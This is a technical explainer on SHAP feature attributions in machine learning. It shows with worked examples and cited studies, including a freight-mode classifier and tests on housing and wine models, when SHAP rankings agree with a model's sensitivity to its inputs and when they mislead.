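# When SHAP feature rankings match a model's sensitivity and when they mislead

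## What a SHAP score measures and what sensitivity measures

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of a machine-learning model. It divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features, giving each a positive or negative share. Analysts then rank the features by the size of their shares and treat the highest-ranked ones as the most important. Lundberg and Lee named the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes it as by far the most widely used way of generating explanations in science, with applications from biology and medicine to physics.

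A trained model can be treated here as a function f that takes a list of d numbers, the features x₁ to x_d, and returns one number. A lender's model might take income, existing debt and years in the current job, and return a probability of default. SHAP is a post-hoc method, which means it is applied after training and doesn't change the model. The analyst feeds altered inputs to the trained model and compares the outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this task attribution and distinguish it from interpretability, by which they mean how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone.

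A SHAP score is related to sensitivity, which is how a model's output changes when an input changes, but the two are different quantities. How well they agree depends on the model, the input and the data the input is compared with. Someone who sees income at the top of a SHAP ranking will probably still draw conclusions about sensitivity from it, namely that a different income would have changed the prediction and that a feature at the bottom could change without affecting it.

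### The Shapley formula

The arithmetic comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees choose to work. To find one employee's due, take every possible group of colleagues, note how much the profit rises when this employee joins the group, and average the rises with suitable weights. In SHAP the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit:

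φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],  with  w(S) = |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

Here φᵢ is the SHAP score of feature i. The sum runs over every set of features S that does not contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 · 2 · 1, and 0! = 1). The value function v(S) stands for the prediction when only the features in S are present, so the square bracket is the change in the prediction from adding feature i to S. The weights w(S) add up to one, so φᵢ is a weighted average of these changes.

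*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses an equivalent definition without weights. The d features join one at a time in some order, and feature i's score is the average change in v when i joins, taken over all d! orders. The weight w(S) is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so absent features need substitute values. The simplest method takes these values from a single reference point r, while features in S keep their actual values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call the result Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

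Take f = x₁·x₂, the input (1,1) and the reference (0,0). There are four sets of present features:

| Features present | Input to the model | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (1,0) | 0 |
| x₂ | (0,1) | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1,1) | 1 |

With d = 2 both weights equal ½. Feature 1 changes nothing when it joins the empty set, and raises the output from 0 to 1 when it joins x₂:

φ₁ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0.5

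By symmetry, x₂ also scores 0.5, so the formula splits the product equally between the two features. The function is a pure interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Here, x₁ has no effect when x₂ is 0 and its full effect when x₂ is 1.

### Interventional and conditional SHAP

A single reference point makes the computation easy, but the choice of point is hard to justify. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example in which gender is one input to a linear model and the reference is a row of zeros. If the data code male as 0, a man's gender gets a score of zero. If they code male as 1, his gender gets a score of −10 in the equivalent model. Analysts therefore usually draw the replacement values from many examples, called the reference data, or the background in the software. The two common ways to draw these values define two versions of SHAP.

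Interventional SHAP draws the absent features from a random row X of the reference data and pays no attention to the values of the features kept:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

E denotes the average over the draws, x_S the actual values of the features in S, and X_rest the drawn values of all the others. Conditional SHAP draws only values consistent with the features kept:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

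Suppose the features are age and years of employment, and the applicant is 22. When age is kept, the interventional version will sometimes fill in thirty years of employment, which is impossible for a 22-year-old. The conditional version fills in only values found among people of that age. In the literature, "marginal" often means interventional, and "observational" means conditional. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree when the features are independent. When features are correlated, the scores generally differ, and conditional SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model never uses.

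The name SHAP covers more than one version of the score. Lundberg and Lee defined the scores with the conditional average, but that average is hard to estimate, so they approximated it with draws that assume independence, which is the interventional formula. For tree-based models, the Python package shap offers an interventional setting and a "tree-path dependent" setting that behaves somewhat like conditional SHAP. According to the textbook chapter *SHAP*, the package used to apply the tree-path setting and now applies the interventional one, so two people who ran SHAP on a random forest some years apart may have computed different versions of the score.

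*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that an interventional score equals the plain average of single-reference scores, one for each row of the reference data. For the product x₁·x₂ at the input (1,1), x₁ scores 0.5, 1, 0 and 0 against the reference rows (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The last two scores are 0 because those rows have the same x₁ as the input. The average is 0.375, a quarter less than the score against (0,0) alone, even though the model and the input are the same.

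In both versions the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[ f(X) ]

This property is completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and Sundararajan and Najmi call efficiency. It holds because every order starts with no features present, where v is the average prediction, and ends with all of them present, where v is f(x). The changes in v in each order therefore sum to f(x) minus the average prediction, and so do the features' average changes across orders. In the two calculations above, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0, and 0.375 + 0.375 = 1 − 0.25.

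Completeness means that the SHAP scores for a prediction sum to a fixed total, the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. If the two are equal, the scores sum to zero, no matter how much a change of input would change the output. A feature's score also depends on how much of the total goes to the other features.

The SHAP ranking for one prediction orders the features by |φᵢ|, the score without its sign. For a ranking over a whole dataset, the usual recipe averages those absolute scores over n explained examples:

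Iᵢ = (1/n) · ( |φᵢ⁽¹⁾| + |φᵢ⁽²⁾| + … + |φᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾| )

The bracketed superscript is the example's index. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but loses their direction. The chapter *SHAP* uses a random forest that classifies penguins, where body mass ranks first with a mean absolute score of 0.25. It makes an understandable and very common mistake by describing this score as body mass "changing the predicted probability" by 25 percentage points. SHAP attributes part of the gap between each penguin's prediction and the mean prediction to body mass, and 0.25 is the average size of that part. Finding how much the probability would change if a penguin's body mass changed requires a separate calculation.

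### Four measures of sensitivity

The separate calculation can take several forms. All of those below run the model again on a changed input, so they concern only the values given to the model. No calculation on f alone can show whether a person could raise their income, or what else in their life would change if they did.

Local sensitivity is how much the output changes when one feature changes by a small amount and the others stay fixed. For a smooth function it is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which does not depend on reference data. For x₁·x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 1 at (1,1). In a linear model the derivative is the coefficient βᵢ, whereas the interventional SHAP score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's mean. A feature with a large coefficient therefore has a SHAP score of zero when its value equals the mean. The output of a tree-based model is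 flat between split points, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and the analyst has to choose a step large enough to cross a split.

A larger move gives the replacement effect, which is how much the output changes when one feature takes a reference value and the others stay fixed:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by rᵢ)

For the product at (1,1) against (0,0), the replacement effect is 1 − 0 = 1 for either feature, twice the SHAP score. Each row of reference data gives its own replacement effect, and one can average these effects with or without their signs, which can give different results. Let f = x₁, let the input be x₁ = 0, and let the reference values be −1 and +1. The two effects are +1 and −1, so the signed average is 0 even though each replacement changes the output by one unit.

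The group deletion effect is the change in output when several top-ranked features are replaced together. It can differ widely from the sum of the single effects. For the product, replacing both features lowers the output by 1, the same as replacing just one. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on loans from the peer-to-peer platform LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, and set up to ten features to their mean values one after another, recording the predicted log odds of default at each step. Replacing features in the order given by interventional SHAP lowered the log odds much more than using the order from conditional SHAP. This kind of test evaluates the ranking as a whole, so if the output drops sharply after three replacements, one of the three may account for the entire drop.

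A decision flip is a change of input that moves the output across the decision threshold. Say a lender approves applicants whose predicted probability of repayment exceeds 0.50. An applicant at 0.90 is still approved after a replacement that lowers the probability by 0.30, but an applicant at 0.52 is refused after one that lowers it by only 0.03. A SHAP ranking for the probability doesn't show how close the applicant is to the threshold, because the threshold enters the Shapley formula only if the analyst explains the yes-or-no decision instead.

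### How much of the score is the replacement effect

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) groups many explanation methods by three choices, one of which is how a method summarizes the effects of removing features as one number per feature. Such summaries include the effect of removing each feature on its own and the Shapley value. With interventional SHAP, these two summaries share a term that can be isolated exactly.

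Among the sets S in the formula, one contains every feature except i. Its size is d − 1, so its weight is

(d − 1)! · 0! / d! = 1/d

The corresponding bracket is the value with all features present minus the value with all features but i present. In the interventional version that is

f(x) − E[ f(x with xᵢ replaced by Xᵢ) ]

which is the signed average of the replacement effects. Write it as R̄ᵢ. Then

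φᵢ = (1/d) · R̄ᵢ + (all other terms)

In all the other terms, at least one other feature has already been replaced by a reference value before feature i changes. Those terms describe the model at inputs that mix the case being explained with other people's data.

In the formula that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use, each possible size of S, from 0 to d − 1, receives a total weight of 1/d, which the sets of that size share equally. The sets range from the empty set, where every other feature is already replaced and feature i acts alone, to the set of all other features, which gives the replacement effect. The replacement effect therefore gets half of the weight in the average with two features, a tenth with ten, and 2 per cent with fifty.

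A product of ten features, with every input at 1 and every reference value at 0, shows the dilution. Replacing any one feature takes the output from 1 to 0. But once one feature has been replaced, the product stays at 0 and replacing another has no effect, so each SHAP score is only 1/10. Completeness gives the same result, because the ten equal scores must sum to the total change of 1. The ranking is still fair here because all ten features tie on both measures, but the scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect, which is ten times larger.

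The order can go wrong as well, though in the smallest case one guarantee holds. With two features, subtracting one score from the other gives

φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2}) = R̄₁ − R̄₂

so the scores and the average replacement effects, signs included, always put the features in the same order. The guarantee is lost once the ranking uses absolute values and the signs differ. It is also lost with a third feature, since sets of intermediate size then enter the comparison and can outweigh the replacement term. Nor does a score of zero rule out a large effect: the other terms may pull in the opposite direction and cancel it. For certain classes of model none of this happens and the measures coincide.

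The link does not hold for conditional SHAP. Suppose the model is x₁·x₂ and the reference data has two equally common rows, (0,0) and (1,1). At the input (1,1), replacing x₁ with a value from the reference data gives an output of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the average effect is 0.5. Conditional SHAP keeps x₂ = 1 and draws x₁ only from rows where x₂ is 1. The only such row also has x₁ = 1, so the last term is 1 − 1 = 0. Because x₂ determines x₁ in this data, the term no longer measures what the model does when x₁ changes alone.

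### Why permutation importance is a different quantity

People often check a SHAP ranking against permutation importance, which many software packages also offer. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* defines it as the decrease in a model's performance score when the values of a single feature are randomly shuffled. The analyst measures the model's error on a dataset, shuffles one column so that each row receives another row's value, and measures how much the error increases. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) repeated the shuffle 30 times per feature to gauge the uncertainty and reported the results beside SHAP scores.

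Permutation importance shuffles a feature's column, much like replacing the feature with draws from reference data, and measures how much accuracy the model loses. It therefore needs the true outcomes, while SHAP scores and the four measures of sensitivity need only the model's outputs. A feature must change predictions to have any permutation importance, but it can change them a great deal and still have none.

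Suppose the true outcome is y = x₁, and a badly fitted model predicts f = x₁ + x₂, where x₂ is noise. Let both features be independent with the same distribution, mean 0 and variance 1. Their interventional SHAP scores are then x₁ and x₂, so they tie in the mean absolute ranking. The model's mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises it to 3, while shuffling x₂ leaves it at 1 because the shuffled values are still noise with the same distribution. The permutation importances are therefore 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, even though changing x₂ from 2 to 0 lowers the prediction by 2. More generally, if a feature is unrelated to the outcome and to the other features in new data, shuffling it leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, so the expected error cannot change, however the model uses the feature.

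Overfitting produces such features in practice, since a flexible model will find patterns in noise. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, simulated 120 rows with five predictors and an outcome, all drawn independently, and fitted a random forest 100 times. The predictors with many distinct values still received inflated SHAP scores. He then trained a forest on the Titanic passenger list, using the passenger's ID number along with age, sex and class. For passenger 42, the ID number received the second-largest score, while class ranked fourth with a much smaller one.

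Loecher regards this as a bias to correct. The ranking is plainly absurd as an account of who survived the Titanic, but it may well describe the forest accurately, because the trees did split on the ID number and their outputs do depend on it. Another of his experiments supports that reading. He fitted two forests to separate parts of some simulated data and compared their SHAP scores on the same rows. For the one informative feature, one forest's scores accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in the other's; for the four noise features, the figure was 5 per cent or less. Each forest responded to the noise in its own way, as one would expect if the scores reflect each model's real dependence on features that are unrelated to the outcome.

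A mismatch between the two rankings therefore need not mean that either is wrong. Wang, Mao and colleagues, in *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, instead treat the permutation ranking as the ground truth. They trained a tree-based model on 1,470 staff records to predict who leaves a company, then chose between SHAP settings by their agreement with that ranking. The interventional setting did better, but only four of its top ten features also appeared in the permutation top ten, and monthly income, which it put first, did not. Income's absence shows at most that shuffling it reduced the model's accuracy less than shuffling each of ten other columns did, which is not enough to conclude that the model is insensitive to income. The tenth of those columns was EmployeeNumber, which its name suggests is a staff identifier, and that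 is a reason to doubt the permutation ranking as a ground truth.

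## Where the ranking holds: additive models and a freight classifier

A model is additive when its output is a constant plus a separate term for each feature:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

In an additive model, each term can follow any curve but depends on only one feature, so the features don't interact. The model's interventional SHAP scores exactly equal the average signed replacement effects, however many features it has.

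### Why the two measures coincide

In the value function of an additive model, each feature in S contributes its actual term, and each absent feature contributes the average of its term over the reference data. When feature i joins S, its own term switches from the average to the actual value and nothing else changes:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[ gᵢ(Xᵢ) ]

The right-hand side is the same for every S. The Shapley formula therefore averages a single number with weights that add up to one, and returns that number. One of the sets contains every feature except i, and its bracket is the average replacement effect R̄ᵢ, so

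φᵢ = R̄ᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[ gᵢ(Xᵢ) ]

In a linear model each term is a coefficient times a value, βᵢxᵢ, and its average is βᵢμᵢ. This gives the linear formula stated earlier:

φᵢ = βᵢxᵢ − βᵢμᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

In a linear model, if a feature has a coefficient of 3, a value of 7 and a mean of 5, its SHAP score is 3 × (7 − 5) = 6. Replacing the 7 with values from the reference data lowers the output by 6 on average.

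Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that interventional SHAP recovers additive models even when the features are correlated. Correlation makes no difference because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each absent feature affects v(S) only through its own average. They also trained an additive model on census data and applied Kernel SHAP, a popular algorithm that estimates interventional scores for any type of model. The scores for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

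Conditional SHAP has this guarantee only when features are independent. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the linear formula for that case and derives a separate value function for dependent features. Take f = x₁ + x₂, where the two features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. At the input (2,0), interventional SHAP gives scores of 2 and 0, which match the replacement effects. Conditional SHAP gives 2.8 and −0.8. Given only x₁ = 2, the expected value of x₂ is 1.6 and the expected output is 3.6. Adding x₂ = 0 then lowers the output to 2, a change of −1.6. When x₂ is added first, the expected output doesn't change, so the score of x₂ is the average of −1.6 and 0. Differences like this are a good reason for the rule, which Sarpong and Commey endorse, that any paper reporting Shapley scores should name the version it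 computed.

### How much interaction the agreement can take

Bordt and von Luxburg also show how SHAP treats models that are not additive. The interventional value function splits any model into main effects, which involve one feature each, pair effects, which involve two, and so on up to an effect of all d features together. Write these as fᵢ, fᵢⱼ, fᵢⱼₖ and so on. The SHAP score divides each effect equally among the features involved:

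φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

Replacing feature i alone removes, on average, every effect that involves it, so the replacement effect counts each of them in full:

R̄ᵢ = fᵢ + Σ fᵢⱼ + Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

The sums run over all the pairs, triples and larger groups that contain i. The two rankings agree if the interactions are small compared with the gaps between the main effects. Suppose feature A has a main effect of 3 and no interactions, while B has a main effect of 2 and a pair effect with a third feature, C. If the pair effect is 0.5, B has a SHAP score of 2.25 and a replacement effect of 2.5, both below A's 3. If the pair effect is 1.5, B's SHAP score is 2.75, still below A's, but its replacement effect is 3.5, above A's. Sarpong and Commey describe interventional SHAP as measuring how the prediction would change if one forced a feature to its baseline value, which is exact for A but not for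 B.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives an extreme case, a product of d independent features that all have mean zero. Every feature gets the same SHAP value, f(x)/d, even if one feature's value is far larger than the others. For x₁·x₂ at the input (10, 0.1), both features score 0.5, and replacing either one lowers the output by 1 on average. But adding 1 to x₂ raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to x₁ raises it by only 0.1.

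Trained models differ greatly in how much their features interact. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of classifier on four datasets and found that additive models predicted fairly well, although at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex data. A random forest trained to predict income relied heavily on effects that involve many features at once.

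The scale of the output matters too. A logistic regression sums its terms to get the log odds, then converts the sum to a probability along an S-shaped curve, so the model is additive in log odds but its features interact in probability. A feature that raises the log odds by 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if the other terms sum to 0, but only from 0.98 to just under 1.00 if they sum to 4. An analyst who explains the log odds and then tests the ranking on probabilities may find a mismatch even in this simple model.

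### Reference data, cancellation and small changes

Even when interactions are weak, a SHAP ranking may not match a replacement test unless the test uses the same reference data as SHAP. For example, if a feature has a coefficient of 2 in a linear model and a value of 10, its SHAP score is zero when the reference mean is also 10, but setting the feature to 0 lowers the output by 20.

If the test measures the size of each change without its sign, the SHAP ranking can be relied on to match it only if positive and negative changes don't cancel in the score. In a linear model, they cancel for a feature at its mean, so that feature scores zero whatever its coefficient. It comes last in the SHAP ranking for that input, though the model may respond to it more strongly than to any other feature.

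Even when the score exactly equals the replacement effect and nothing cancels, it can be a poor guide to the effect of a small change. Kumar and colleagues use a model with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and reference data with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the score is 2. Since x = 1 is the peak of the curve, moving x in either direction lowers the output, although a person with this positive score might expect a higher x to raise it. Bordt and von Luxburg note more generally that SHAP scores do not depend on how the function behaves close to the input and are unrelated to its gradient.

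### The effect of units

A ranking over a whole dataset also depends on how widely each feature varies. If the explained examples come from the same population as the reference data, the mean absolute SHAP score in a linear model is

Iᵢ = |βᵢ| · E|xᵢ − μᵢ|

or the size of the coefficient times the feature's mean absolute deviation, its average distance from the mean. Suppose a linear risk score adds 1 point for each year of age and 5 points for each missed payment. Ages lie 10 years from their mean on average, and counts of missed payments lie 1 from theirs.

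| Feature | Coefficient | Mean absolute deviation | Mean absolute SHAP score | Effect of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

SHAP ranks age first, but a one-unit change in missed payments changes the risk score the most. The model has no interactions, and both calculations are correct. SHAP ranks age higher because people's ages differ a lot, so age accounts for more of the differences between their risk scores.

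If the lender recorded age in decades, the coefficient would be 10 and the mean absolute deviation 1. The SHAP score would still be 10, but a one-unit change in age would now move the risk score by 10 points, so age would come first on both measures. Changing the units can therefore change a ranking by one-unit effects but not a SHAP ranking. Moving each feature by its own mean absolute deviation removes this dependence and gives 10 and 5, the same as SHAP. But a person who wants to know how much one more missed payment would change the risk score needs the 5 points in the last column, which the SHAP ranking does not show.

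### A freight classifier

Most trained classifiers have interactions, so only a test can show how well their SHAP rankings match their behaviour. Balfaqih and Arief (2026) ran such a test in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, using 5,964 shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health goods under PEPFAR, a US aid programme. Their models predict whether a shipment travelled by air or by surface (truck or ship). The 47 features are four numbers (quantity, value, unit price and weight), 38 yes-or-no indicators for the destination country and five for the product group. The six models are a logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Their average accuracy on test shipments ranged from 83.3 to 86.8 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for always predicting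 air.

Balfaqih and Arief wrote their own version of Kernel SHAP and checked it on the logistic regression, for which the linear formula gives exact scores in log odds. Its scores matched the exact ones to within 0.000005. They then trained each model on 20 random splits of the data and each time ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP score over 100 test shipments.

For the test itself, they replaced the k highest-ranked features with their training means, for k from 0 to 10. At each step they recorded how far the predicted probability of air transport moved and how many predictions flipped between air and surface. They repeated this with features in random order and with a ranking from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), another common explanation method. LIME makes many perturbed copies of an input, fits a simple linear model to the predictions for them, giving more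 weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses its coefficients as the explanation. The results for five features, averaged over the six models, were:

| Five features chosen by | Change with training means (points) | Predictions flipped | Change with random training values (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.3 | 22.5% | 19.3 |
| LIME | 16.3 | 17.8% | 17.9 |
| Random order | 4.7 | 5.2% | 5.9 |

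SHAP's top five features moved predictions about four times as much as random ones. The gap appeared in every model, since the smallest change from the SHAP features was 14.0 points and the largest from random features was 7.2.

The last column comes from a check on the replacement values. The mean of a yes-or-no indicator is a fraction, but any real shipment has a value of 0 or 1. Nigeria, for example, received 748 of the 5,964 shipments, so its indicator averages about 0.13. Balfaqih and Arief therefore also replaced each feature with values drawn at random from the training data, and the gap remained. The SHAP ranking beat all 20 random orders in each of the 120 combinations of model and data split.

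This is good evidence that the models use SHAP's top-ranked features, at least as a group. But random features are a weak baseline in this dataset. Most of the 47 features barely affect any of the models, and a random choice of five contains none of the four numerical features about 63 per cent of the time.

Like other group deletion tests, this one provides little evidence about the order within the top five, because replacing all five together gives the same result whatever their order. The results for smaller k depend on the order, but Balfaqih and Arief compared them with random features, not with other orders of the same five. To find out whether the first feature matters more than the second, an analyst would have to replace each one separately.

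The ranking may also understate the importance of features near the bottom. In a linear model, an indicator that equals 1 for a share p of cases has a mean absolute SHAP score of 2p(1 − p) times its coefficient. Fourteen of the countries have fewer than 20 shipments each, so their scores would be less than 0.7 per cent of their coefficients. Such a country could determine the prediction for its few shipments and still rank near the bottom for the whole dataset.

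The test is also limited because it replaces feature values much as SHAP does. Both ignore correlations between features, so either can produce a shipment with two destination countries or none. Kumar and colleagues argue that a model has learned little about inputs so unlike its training data, and that its outputs there may be irrelevant to explaining a real case. Those outputs still matter if the aim is to describe the function f. But if the aim is to learn how predictions would differ between realistic shipments, SHAP and the test share a weakness that comparing them cannot detect. Balfaqih and Arief acknowledge this and suggest replacements that preserve the links between features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid the country problem by treating each categorical variable as one feature, which the model converts to indicators only after SHAP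 has filled in a value.

The group test is coarse, since LIME's top five features did nearly as well as SHAP's even though LIME estimates something closer to local sensitivity. For single shipments, the two methods can differ in sign. Balfaqih and Arief examined a delivery of 7,301 test kits to Nigeria and found that, for most of the models, the quantity had a positive SHAP score and a negative LIME coefficient. The same happens in a linear model whenever a coefficient is negative and the feature's value is below the mean. With β = −2 and a value 3 below the mean, the SHAP score is +6 because the low value raises the output relative to the average, but increasing the feature would lower the output.

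The six models also disagreed about which features come first. On average, two models' top-five lists shared only 44 per cent of the features that appeared in either list. The logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied largely on the destination and product indicators, and the other three models on quantity, price, weight and value. Each model's ranking still passed the test on that model, which suggests that the differences are real and that a SHAP ranking describes one trained model rather than freight transport in general. Correlated features make the disagreement worse, because, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, their order can reverse between models with the same error.

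### Changing one feature at a time

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested rankings by changing single features. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester checks whether outputs for related inputs stand in the expected relation to each other. Here, moving a high-ranked feature should change the prediction more than moving a low-ranked one by the same amount. They used two standard datasets, Californian house prices with 8 features and wine quality ratings with 11. For each, they trained 85 models and kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the best. This left 16 models for the houses and 27 for the wines, all based on decision trees.

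On the housing data, moving the top-ranked SHAP feature changed the prediction more than moving the bottom-ranked one in 94 per cent of cases. On the wine data it did so in 74 per cent, a low rate for a comparison between the two ends of the ranking. Across all features, the rank correlation between the SHAP scores and the changes in output was 0.63 for the houses and 0.29 for the wines. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and random scores give about 0. LIME had slightly higher correlations on both datasets, as expected of a method that estimates local slopes.

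Spieker and colleagues also compared pairs of models that agree on the top feature. Moving that feature should shift both predictions in the same direction, but it did not in about 14 per cent of the applicable pairs on the wine data and 1 per cent on the housing data. This test measures consistency between models. A ranking by absolute scores gives no direction, so these failures don't contradict it. The sizes of the scores were less reliable than their order. When Spieker and colleagues moved the top two features in turn, the ratio of the two output changes differed from the ratio of the two scores by more than their tolerance in 51 per cent of cases for the houses and 70 per cent for the wines. About three in ten of the features with scores near zero still shifted the prediction or the explanation noticeably when moved.

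Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation need not mean a faulty explanation. Even a linear model with exact SHAP scores can fail the test. Suppose two standardized features have coefficients 3 and 1 and lie 0.1 and 2 standard deviations above their means. The second feature has the higher SHAP score, 2 against 0.3, but moving each feature by one standard deviation changes the output by 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The result also depends on the size of the move, especially for tree-based models. Spieker and colleagues chose the size from preliminary experiments and ran the tests on 50 inputs per dataset. Their figures show how often this one kind of sensitivity disagrees with the SHAP order, and some of the disagreements would occur with any correct implementation.

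### Sampling noise in the scores

A mismatch can also come from how the software estimates the scores. Exact calculation needs the value of every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Kernel SHAP therefore usually evaluates only a sample of the sets, and analysts often use a small sample of the reference data. The ranking may change when the same code is run again on the same model and input.

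The linear formula gives the likely size of the noise from the reference data. With K random reference rows, the sample mean typically misses the true mean by σᵢ/√K, where σᵢ is the feature's standard deviation, so the score misses by |βᵢ|σᵢ/√K. That is a tenth of |βᵢ|σᵢ with 100 rows and a fortieth with 1,600. An error of a tenth will not change which feature ranks first if that feature leads by a wide margin, but it can easily reorder features whose scores are close.

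Hwang and colleagues measured this instability on several datasets by explaining each prediction five times, each time with a different sample of 100 reference rows. On Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 loan records with ten features, they used a neural network called FT-Transformer. The top feature for the same applicant differed between two runs 42.9 per cent of the time. Their budget of 1,024 feature sets covers every set that ten features can form, so the differences probably come from the choice of reference rows. The set of top three features differed in 49 per cent of comparisons with 100 reference rows and in 19 per cent with 1,600. On two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature differed in only 4 to 6 per cent of comparisons.

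The network gave one applicant in the German Credit data, for example, a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk, but no two of the five runs produced the same top three features. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. Anyone who compared just one of these rankings with the effect of changing each feature could have found a mismatch that would not appear with another run.

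More computation sometimes removes the disagreement between runs. The Diabetes data has 8 features and 313 training rows, so Hwang and colleagues could use every row and every feature set, and the disagreement fell to practically zero. German Credit has 16 features, which form 65,536 sets. With all the training rows but only 1,024 of those sets, two runs on a neural network still disagreed about the top three features in roughly 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons.

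A steadier ranking is not always closer to the one the full data would give. A common shortcut summarizes the reference data with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much better but moved the scores away from those based on all the training rows. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 89 per cent of comparisons when the reference data were summarized with k-means, and in 6 per cent when rows were chosen at random. Balfaqih and Arief used 25 k-means points in the freight study, so some features might have ranked differently with the full training data, although the top five they found clearly affect the predictions.

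## Two features that can stand in for each other

Two features are redundant for a prediction when either one is enough to produce it. Replacing one of them changes nothing, because the other still supports the prediction, but SHAP gives both a share. A function of three features is enough to show the effect:

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1·x₃

The output is 1.1 at the input (1,1,1) and 0 at the reference (0,0,0). Since x₃ has its own additive term, its SHAP score equals its replacement effect, 0.1. For x₁, the Shapley formula averages four changes:

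| Features already present | Output before x₁ joins | Output after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The score of x₁ is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5, and by symmetry x₂ also scores 0.5. But setting either one to 0 alone leaves the output at 1.1 because the other is still 1. Only x₃ has a replacement effect, although it ranks last.

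This ranking would pass a group deletion test like the one on the freight models, because replacing the top two features together lowers the output by 1, while replacing x₃ and one of the others lowers it by only 0.1. The effect of a small change depends on its direction. Raising x₁ to 1.1 raises the output by 0.1, but lowering it to 0.9 has no effect.

If a product takes the place of the maximum, the scores stay the same and the replacement effects of x₁ and x₂ go from nothing to the whole term:

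| | max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1·x₃ | x₁·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores of x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Replacement effects of x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 0.1 |
| Effect of replacing x₁ and x₂ together | 1 | 1 |

### Why the average hides the difference

Suppose we add x₁ and x₂ one at a time. With the maximum, the first feature raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. With the product, the output rises only when both are present, so the second feature adds the full 1. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so its average contribution is 0.5 in both models. This average combines what a feature adds when it comes first with what it adds when it comes last, while the replacement effect depends only on what it adds when it comes last.

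The main and pair effects from the previous section give the same result. Relative to (0,0), the maximum has a main effect of 1 for each feature and a pair effect of −1, which corrects for counting the same unit twice. The product has no main effects and a pair effect of +1. SHAP adds half of the pair effect to each main effect, while the replacement effect includes all of it:

maximum: φ₁ = 1 − ½ = 0.5,  R₁ = 1 − 1 = 0

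product: φ₁ = 0 + ½ = 0.5,  R₁ = 0 + 1 = 1

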